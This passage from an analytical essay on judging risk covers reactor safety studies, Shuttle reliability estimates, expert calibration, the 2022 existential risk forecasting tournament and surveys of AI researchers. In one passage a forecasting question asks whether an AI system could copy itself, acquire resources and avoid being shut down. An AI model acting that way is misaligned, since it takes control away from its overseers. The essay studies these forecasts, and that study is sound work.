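The NRC's next major assessment, of five American plants, tried to measure the uncertainty properly. Where data and computer models could not settle an important question, such as how much pressure a containment building could withstand, the NRC asked a panel of specialists for probability distributions. It used these distributions in the calculation, so the results were ranges instead of single numbers. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, report that the work involved several hundred experts over several years. Reviewers criticised the first draft so heavily that the NRC rewrote much of the analysis and told readers to stop using the original results.

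The final report, the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), acknowledged that the analysis could not measure some factors well, including common-cause failures, sabotage, wrong actions by operators, and differences in how seriously the companies running the plants took safety. It also advised caution about any estimated risk at or below one in ten million per reactor-year, because events outside the analysis could matter more. Ord and colleagues described this problem with their formula for flawed arguments.

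The NRC analysed earthquakes and fires at only two of the five plants. In one example in the report, the estimated rate of core damage was 4 per 100,000 reactor-years from failures inside the plant and 19 per 100,000 from earthquakes, using one of two sets of earthquake estimates. Leaving out earthquakes would have reduced that total by about four-fifths. The Lewis group had already rejected the 1975 study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

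### Core melts since 1975

Three accidents have melted the cores of five large commercial power reactors: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. The table compares this record with the 1975 rate of 1 in 20,000, using rounded totals for reactor-years. The middle row covers only the two types of water-cooled reactor that Rasmussen's team studied.

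| Reactors | Reactor-years | Core melts expected | Accidents | Reactors melted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| The two types studied, worldwide | 15,000 | 0.75 | 2 | 4 |
| All power reactors | 20,000 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The expected number of core melts in the last row is 20,000 × 1/20,000 = 1. The world has had five times as many core melts as the 1975 rate implies if each reactor is counted, and three times as many if each accident is counted. The factor of five is exactly at the edge of the study's stated uncertainty. The table leaves out partial melts in early gas-cooled and experimental reactors, and including them would widen the gap.

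If core-melt accidents were independent and the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year were correct, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more in 20,000 reactor-years. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.6 to 9 times the 1975 estimate. That estimate was also a median. If the factor of 5 marks the ends of a 90% range, the mean is about 1.6 times higher, and the expected number of accidents rises from 1 to 1.6. The 1975 estimate was probably too low by a small factor, but three accidents are too few to rule out bad luck.

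Counting accidents is fairer than counting reactors because the three meltdowns at Fukushima were not independent. The tsunami flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment of several reactors at once, much as in the pump example. If the three reactors had failed independently at the rate estimated in 1975, the chance of all three melting down in a given week would have been about one in 10¹⁸.

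The study covered American plants of a particular generation, which is a good reason to exclude Chernobyl from the comparison, since it had a very different design and no comparable containment building. It is a weaker reason to exclude Fukushima, where the reactors that melted down were General Electric boiling-water designs of the same family as Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, one of the two plants that Rasmussen's team analysed. However, the tsunami risk was specific to the Japanese site, and the team had not assessed it.

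Owners and regulators improved operator training and control rooms after Three Mile Island, and many plants acquired portable pumps and generators after Fukushima. These changes should have reduced the number of accidents, which makes the shortfall in the original estimate harder to excuse. Rasmussen's team had warned against applying its rate to 1,000 reactors in the year 2000, because it expected later plants to be safer.

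The study did better at identifying weak points. It had ranked small coolant leaks, routine disturbances that force a shutdown, and human error among the important sources of risk. In September 1978 the Lewis group complained that the NRC was giving these too little attention. Six months later, at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open after a routine disturbance, coolant escaped, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The containment held back most of the radioactivity, as the study's team had expected in a typical core melt.

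### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle *Challenger* broke up soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely such a loss had been. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports answers from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and managers the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

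A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the Shuttle's two boosters. That is about 1 in 25, but many were early failures of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature rockets. He wrote that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle needed both boosters to work, so its risk of a booster failure was about twice the rate for a single rocket.

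NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew. They wrote that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Estimates for the Shuttle's main engines differed in the same way. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman used the test record, which showed about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running. Thirteen of these came in the first half, so engineers had evidently fixed many of the faults. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. Since an engine ran for about 500 seconds on each mission, this gave a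 chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the known but unfixed faults.

Managers had also treated warnings as reassurance. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints on earlier flights, although the designers had intended no erosion. On one flight the gas eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it with a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, which an engineer would call a failure even though the bridge is still standing.

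NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times, ending in 2011, and lost two vehicles, *Challenger* on the 25th flight and *Columbia* on the 113th, a rate of 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the expected number of losses would have been 1.35, and the chance of two or more would have been 39%. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more would have been about one in a million.

Feynman collected the engineers' estimates after the *Challenger* accident, so hindsight may have raised them. The 110 later flights, one of which ended in a loss, provide a cleaner test. That record is more than 300 times as probable with a risk of 1 in 100 per flight as with the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. This is strong evidence against the managers' figure, even though NASA had redesigned the booster joints before those flights.

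But even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. In 2011 NASA safety analysts used the Shuttle's final risk model, which drew on 30 years of experience, to estimate in hindsight the risk of losing the vehicle and crew. They put it at about 1 in 10 per flight in the early years and about 1 in 90 by the end. At 1 in 10, the first 25 flights should have produced two or three losses, and there was a 27% chance of one or none. The early figure is a model estimate, made by analysts who knew which parts had turned out to be dangerous. If it is roughly right, the early crews were lucky, and the string of successful flights encouraged the managers' confidence.

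### Testing experts on questions with known answers

Both cases raise the question of whose judgement to trust. A person's position at NASA was a poor guide, and the 1990 reactor study weighted the members of each panel equally. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that tests experts before using their estimates. He called it the classical model because its test resembles those of classical statistics.

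Organisers of a study ask each expert about ten questions from the expert's own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a median, a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The truth should then fall outside the range between the low and high values about once in ten questions. When it falls inside the range, it should be above the median about as often as below.

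The organisers score an expert's calibration as the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. If one of ten true answers lies above the expert's ranges and the other nine are split five and four around the medians, the expert scores about 0.68. An expert with five of the ten outside the ranges, two below and three above, scores about 0.014. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so that nobody can do well just by giving enormous ranges. The product is the expert's weight in the final answer, but experts whose calibration score is too low get no weight.

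Most experts do badly, even on questions about their own subjects. Abigail Colson and Cooke looked at 33 studies carried out after 2006, involving about 320 experts, and found that only about three in ten experts reached a calibration score of 0.05, the usual threshold in statistics. The experts were typically overconfident, giving ranges that were too narrow.

Combining the experts' estimates helped, and weighting them by performance usually helped more. Colson and Cooke derived the weights from some of the test questions and checked them on the rest. On Cooke's combined measure of calibration and narrowness, the performance-weighted panel scored higher than the equally weighted one in about three-quarters of the studies. Equally weighted panels were often well calibrated too, but their ranges were wider because they kept the experts whose answers were far from everyone else's.

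Critics have questioned this evidence because the early comparisons used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours performance weighting. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen held questions back one at a time and found that performance weighting had no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke and his colleagues replied that removing a single question distorts the weights and penalises their method. Later checks that held back larger groups of questions were more favourable to the method, but they still used Cooke's own measure of success.

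Ten questions are also very few, since an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 15% chance of getting nine or ten right. The test questions have to resemble the real ones as well, and a reactor engineer who knows how often pumps fail may know much less about how molten fuel behaves. Nobody can check the resemblance directly for an event that has never happened.

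Reactor and Shuttle engineers had failure records for individual parts and warnings from near misses, and they understood how the parts worked together. Using this evidence, they probably underestimated the risk for the whole machine by a factor of about three to ten. NASA's managers disregarded similar evidence and underestimated the risk by a factor of more than a thousand. For a well-understood machine, this kind of analysis can find the weak points and give the rough size of the risk, though the true risk may be several times higher than estimated. The analysis depends on engineers being able to list most of the ways the machine can fail. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) consider this a poor assumption for advanced AI systems.

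## The 2022 tournament on existential risk and how its forecasts have fared

Estimates of the risk of human extinction rest mostly on judgement, because nobody can test it part by part as engineers test pumps and booster seals. For some years the best-known figures were the personal estimates in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. In 2021 Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger applied for a grant to ask a large group of people instead. The Forecasting Research Institute, which they help to run, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of its shorter-range questions have since resolved, so its participants now have a partial track record.

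### Four stages and a substitute for the truth

The tournament had 169 participants. Hadshar gives the split as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her tables include answers from 88 superforecasters, so she has probably swapped the two figures. Everyone had to estimate the probability of the main risks by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions and could answer more.

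Karger described the tournament's design in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "risk from AI" for anything from annoyance to extinction. Participants first forecast alone, then revised their answers in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and finally each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants had to explain their reasoning throughout, and they wrote more than five million words.

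The organisers wanted to reward accuracy as well as persuasive explanations, but they could not wait until 2100 to score the forecasts. Karger and colleagues had warned in their March 2022 paper recommending the log score that ordinary tournaments suit existential risk badly, partly because it is hard to find short-range events that help much in predicting long-range ones. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030, which rewards participants for predicting other skilled people's answers.

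Suppose a participant thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100. She predicts that the superforecasters' median will be 0.5% and the experts' 4%. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so she would score well. Her own 5% does not affect her score, so she has no reason to disguise it.

The method assumes that someone who has understood the evidence and arguments can predict what informed people will conclude from them, while someone who has barely read the material can't. Hadshar cites evidence that people who do well at this also tend to forecast near-term events accurately, but it is unknown whether the same holds for events decades away. The method also can't detect a mistake that everyone shares, since the highest score would go to whoever predicted the mistake.

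### The estimates

The table gives the median probabilities of catastrophe and extinction by 2100. The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people alive. The expert figures for AI and nuclear war come only from specialists in those subjects, about 30 for AI and about 10 for nuclear war.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
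|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0.9 |

The two groups agreed almost exactly about natural causes. Karger takes this as evidence against the idea that experts exaggerate every danger, and he notes that people can estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts from millions of years of data. The groups converged on the base rate where they had one, but their estimates of risks without one differed by a factor of six to eight. Their agreement does not prove that the natural figure is right, since both groups could have read the same published estimates. The figure is equivalent to about one in two million per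 year, well below the upper limit of one in 100,000 implied by humanity's survival so far.

The two groups differed much more over whether there would be an AI catastrophe at all than over whether one would go on to kill nearly everyone. Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe puts the chance of that second step at about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. These figures are rough, because medians don't obey the rules of probability exactly. For nuclear war, the superforecasters' ratio is under 2%. The gap between their ratios for AI and nuclear war is surprising, because a common argument among the teams was that it would be extremely hard for AI to kill people in remote places and that it would have little reason to try. The same argument applies at least as well to nuclear war, and the superforecasters seem to have given it much more weight there.

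The experts expected powerful AI sooner than the superforecasters did, but not by much, so timing could explain only part of the gap. The median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046 among experts and 2060 among superforecasters. The groups disagreed more about how such systems would affect the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2 to 3%.

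After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with the 0.225% that the same people had given for extinction from AI without the assumption. The experts' median was 6%, compared with 2%. Hadshar concludes that AGI would more than quadruple the superforecasters' estimate. However, the question as she quotes it was about human extinction and did not specify AI as the cause, and 1% and 6% are also the two groups' medians for extinction from any cause without the assumption. Read literally, the answers would mean that AGI makes no difference. Most participants probably had AI in mind, but the wording makes the size of the increase uncertain.

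Superforecasters gave a low probability to an AI catastrophe by 2100 and thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both the superforecasters and the experts gave the largest share to AI.

### Why the groups did not converge

Participants' probabilities hardly converged during the tournament, though those of two people who reason well, trust each other and share all their evidence should. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite payments for persuading others.

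Karger and colleagues, in their journal article on the tournament, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions whose answers would never embarrass them. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. This fits their explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that someone who expects dangerous AI in 2050 has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024.

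The same people overestimated how high other participants' long-range estimates of AI risk would be. People often assume that others think as they do, so a participant with an unusually high estimate will tend to predict high estimates from everyone else and get a poor reciprocal score, whether or not the danger is real. In the tournament, participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, who numbered only five, and 3% among all AI experts. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Many superforecasters have been discussing forecasts with one another for years, so their advantage may come more from familiarity than from insight.

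The format may also have discouraged persuasion. In comments on the institute's announcement, several participants said they had argued in slow comment threads with a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and had forgotten the details by the time replies arrived, often more than a week later.

### Twenty-two people and the search for a decisive question

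In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group, more time and video calls. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard.

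Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement. The researchers therefore looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. They asked participants how likely various events were by 2030 and what they would believe about 2100 if each event did or did not happen. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer to one of the top questions would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of participants.

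The sceptics' answers to the METR question show why the figure is so small. They gave the event about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If the event does not happen, they should lower their estimate only to about 0.09% to be consistent, because 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% is about 0.1%. They were therefore 99% sure that their estimate would barely change. The actual change could still exceed the expected 5%, since the sceptics might have been wrong about the event's 1% chance. But even a tenfold rise would leave their estimate at a twentieth of the concerned group's.

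Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned), so progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux of their dispute. They differed over what would follow. The median date at which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 in the sceptical group.

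The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and saw more capable AI as a similar newcomer. Each side chose a different class of past events for comparison. Neither class provides a base rate of the kind the asteroid record does, and no event before 2030 is likely to show which class is the right one.

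### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports scores for forecasts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, out of 172 in the tournament. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

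Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Their success is therefore limited evidence that they can forecast catastrophes, since a rule that always predicted no extinction would be right every year until an extinction happened.

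The largest surprises were in AI. The questions covered three standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). Another question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

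| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters did worse on all four outcomes. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. That would be strong evidence if the outcomes were independent, but they all depended on how fast language models improved. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1. Some of the teams had argued for caution because earlier predictions of advanced AI had been premature, which was a reasonable use of the record but turned out to be wrong in this case.

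The superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

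In all these examples, the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI, where change was fast, but less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. The near-tie in overall accuracy may therefore depend on the mix of questions. A tournament with more questions about AI and fewer about climate might have put the experts ahead.

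The AI results are a reason to distrust the superforecasters' sense of how fast AI is moving, but a weaker reason to distrust their estimates of extinction risk. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics already expected very powerful AI this century and still gave a very low probability of existential catastrophe. Learning that such AI will arrive sooner should raise their estimate somewhat, because it leaves less time to prepare and more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. It does not weaken their main reasons for optimism, such as the difficulty of killing everyone.

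### Accuracy and the size of the risk

The organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range estimates to trust. If the participants who forecast 2024 most accurately had mostly given low probabilities of extinction, that would have been some reason to prefer low estimates. The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

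The test was not very sensitive. Several questions concerned the same technologies, and if every pair of the 38 questions had a correlation of 0.1, the full set would be about as informative as eight independent questions. Many participants also answered only some of the shorter-range questions. Their scores must therefore reflect a good deal of luck, which makes real relationships harder to detect.

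If a quarter of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences in skill and the rest is luck, the observed correlation would be half the true one, because luck shrinks it by the square root of a quarter. If skill had a true correlation of −0.3 with estimated risk, so that better forecasters tended to be less worried, the observed correlation would be about −0.15. With 169 participants, chance alone produces correlations between about −0.15 and 0.15 in 95% of cases, so the researchers would miss the relationship about half the time. Among the 30 or so AI experts, that range is more than twice as wide. Even so, a very strong relationship would probably have shown up.

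Most of the participants were also already good forecasters, and correlations tend to be weaker among people of similar skill than across the whole population. More basically, skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with skill at judging the risk of extinction. More questions like the hydrogen one would help measure the first skill precisely but would provide no evidence about the second.

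So the null result does not show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to existential risk, but it does mean that neither side can cite a better short-range record to support its long-range estimates. It also removes one possible reason to trust the low estimates of participants with high reciprocal scores. Hadshar wrote that those estimates would deserve more weight if high reciprocal scores correlated with overall accuracy, but the participants who were most accurate on the first 38 questions were no less worried than the rest.

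### Selection, anchoring and effort

Critics have asked whether the experts were typical of their fields. A call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

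The organisers had two analysts classify the applicants by their publications and work history, with a third to resolve disagreements. This checked that the experts knew their subjects, but the tournament report says they were not a representative sample. Karger adds that their estimates were roughly in line with earlier academic surveys of experts, though volunteers worried about extinction may be overrepresented in those as well. The median of 3% for extinction from AI is best read as the view of about 30 specialists who chose to spend months on the question. Larger surveys of AI researchers have a different problem, since their respondents usually spend only minutes on the question.

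Another criticism is that participants may have anchored, or stayed close to numbers they had just seen. The background material for the AI questions listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. One participant suspected that people had treated the highest figures on the list as the limit of respectable opinion. The list could well have influenced the answers, but it can't easily explain the gap between the groups, because the superforecasters saw the same list and gave a median of 0.38% for extinction. Karger says nobody yet knows how best to obtain forecasts of very unlikely events, since most research on forecasting has used questions whose true probabilities lie between 20% and 80%.

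Some participants also complained that others made little effort. One said that only about a third of his team had joined the discussion. Another had seen people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A few absurd answers barely move a median, but they suggest that some forecasters were not thinking hard.

Karger replies that critics can say this of any such project, and that they should explain how much effort would be enough. Participants in the 2023 collaboration spent dozens of hours on the question and still disagreed, and he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have led them to agree. This is a fair answer to the claim that more effort would have produced agreement, but not to the worry that it would have produced better estimates, which could have improved even if the participants still disagreed.

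### Questions that resolve in 2030

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. They cover the cost of hydrogen, the amount of carbon captured from the air, global temperature, employment in rich countries and any use of nuclear weapons that causes significant casualties. Most questions from the 2023 collaboration also resolve by then. The organisers will then be able to check whether people who were accurate over two years were also accurate over eight, which nobody has yet shown for this group.

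Some of the outcomes will provide little evidence about whether to trust the superforecasters or the experts, because the two groups agree. Both expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. On other questions, one outcome would be much stronger evidence than the other. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

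The direct forecasts of catastrophe will be the least useful for judging which group forecasts better, unless a catastrophe happens. Superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2030, and AI experts gave 0.35%. If none has happened by then, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of about 1.003 to 1.

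## Surveys and standing panels of AI experts

The 30 or so AI specialists in the 2022 tournament had months to think about their answers. Surveys take only a few minutes per question but reach thousands of researchers, so they are better evidence of what the field as a whole believes, though not necessarily of what will happen.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the second and third rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2022 they wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied, a response rate of 17%. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, wrote to about 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. They offered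 $50 for about 15 minutes' work.

Each respondent in 2023 received one of three randomly chosen questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the general question is about such an outcome caused by future AI advances. The second is about one caused by people's inability to control advanced AI systems, and the third adds a limit of 100 years to the general question.

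| Wording in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The mean answer to the general question was 16.2%, more than three times the median. The researchers' answers varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked language models the same question and found that their answers varied far less than the researchers'.

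The mean and median differ because a minority of very high answers pulls the mean up, and no answer can fall below zero to offset them. If ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.3%. If the most worried researcher lowered her answer from 80% to 30%, the mean would fall to 11.3% and the median would stay at 5%.

The median describes a typical researcher. Someone who needs a single probability, and thinks each of the ten equally likely to be right, should use the mean. But nearly half of that mean comes from one person's 80%, so its usefulness depends on whether the most worried researchers know something that the others don't. The geometric mean, which the *Reactor Safety Study* used for its control rods, would be zero here, because a single answer of zero makes the whole product zero.

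### Wording and format

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the second question in the table should have produced lower answers than the first, but its answers were slightly higher. Different people answered the two questions, and the gap between 47% and 51% is small enough to be chance, but the expected drop did not appear. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The 100-year limit did lower the answers, as it should.

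A change of format had a larger effect. The survey also asked all respondents to imagine "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The mean for the worst of the five, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 9%. This question assumed such machines would arrive and included other terrible outcomes besides extinction, so its mean should if anything have been higher than the 16.2% for the general question. People seem to assign less probability to the worst outcome when they also have to consider four others. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to all these questions as mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians but not for the means.

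Forecasts of dates were even more sensitive to how the question was framed. Half of the respondents gave the years by which machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half gave the probability that it would be feasible by certain years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

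Some respondents answered a similar question about when machines could do every human occupation, instead of every task. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The two events should happen at about the same time, since an occupation consists of tasks. The occupation question followed several about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded people how much some jobs involve. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap, and they count such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

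### Round numbers and the 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the median answer to the general question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, up from about 47% in 2023, and 26% gave at least 25%.

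The median doubled because people answer in round numbers. If many people say 5% and many others say 10%, the median will usually be one or the other, and it can double when the share of people answering above 5% rises by a few percentage points. The median can also stay the same when answers change substantially. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% to "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%. Researchers' concern probably rose a little between 2023 and 2024, but much less than the doubled median suggests.

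Rounding could also hide very small probabilities. This may have happened with the American graduates whose estimates fell sharply when they answered in odds instead of percentages. Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might affect their respondents, though training in mathematics should make them less prone to it.

They also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. If 5% were mainly a careless way of writing "almost zero", those researchers should have given lower probabilities. This is only weak evidence against the rounding explanation, since people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject.

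### Who answers

A 15% response rate leaves a lot of room for error in principle. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general question gave a probability of at least 10%. The true share among all the researchers invited could be anywhere from about 7%, if none of the nonrespondents would have given such an answer, to 92%, if all of them would have. Arguments about the survey therefore depend on indirect evidence about the people who did not reply.

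Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey might have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods answers several such criticisms. The invitation gave the subject only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, which suggests that few quit because of the extinction questions. Half of the respondents saw questions about misinformation, inequality and other everyday harms before any question mentioned extinction.

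The best evidence that enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the headline figure comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. They had little reason to take part out of concern about extinction, and their median was also 5%. The match is less reassuring than it looks, because 5% is a popular round number and a median at such a number would barely move even if the groups differed a good deal. Each group's mean, or its share of answers above 10%, would help show whether they did.

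Some smaller biases affect the results in different directions. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to take part, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to take part, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Portfolio reports that the 2024 round had a response rate of 10% and probably underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

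Surveys with stronger self-selection can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that put a nearly identical question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. Selection is unlikely to be the only reason for the difference from 5%, because the audience chose from ranges instead of writing a number, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded", and more than two years of progress in AI separated the surveys.

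An open-ended question can make the risk seem much less prominent. In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Portfolio points out that this is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a person can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. AI Impacts notes that the other survey had a response rate of only 4%.

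Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers might not be a sample of experts on the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* finds that many people with strong machine learning skills have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Specialists in AI safety know those ideas, but many chose the field because they were already worried, so surveying only them would select for people who found the arguments convincing.

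### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

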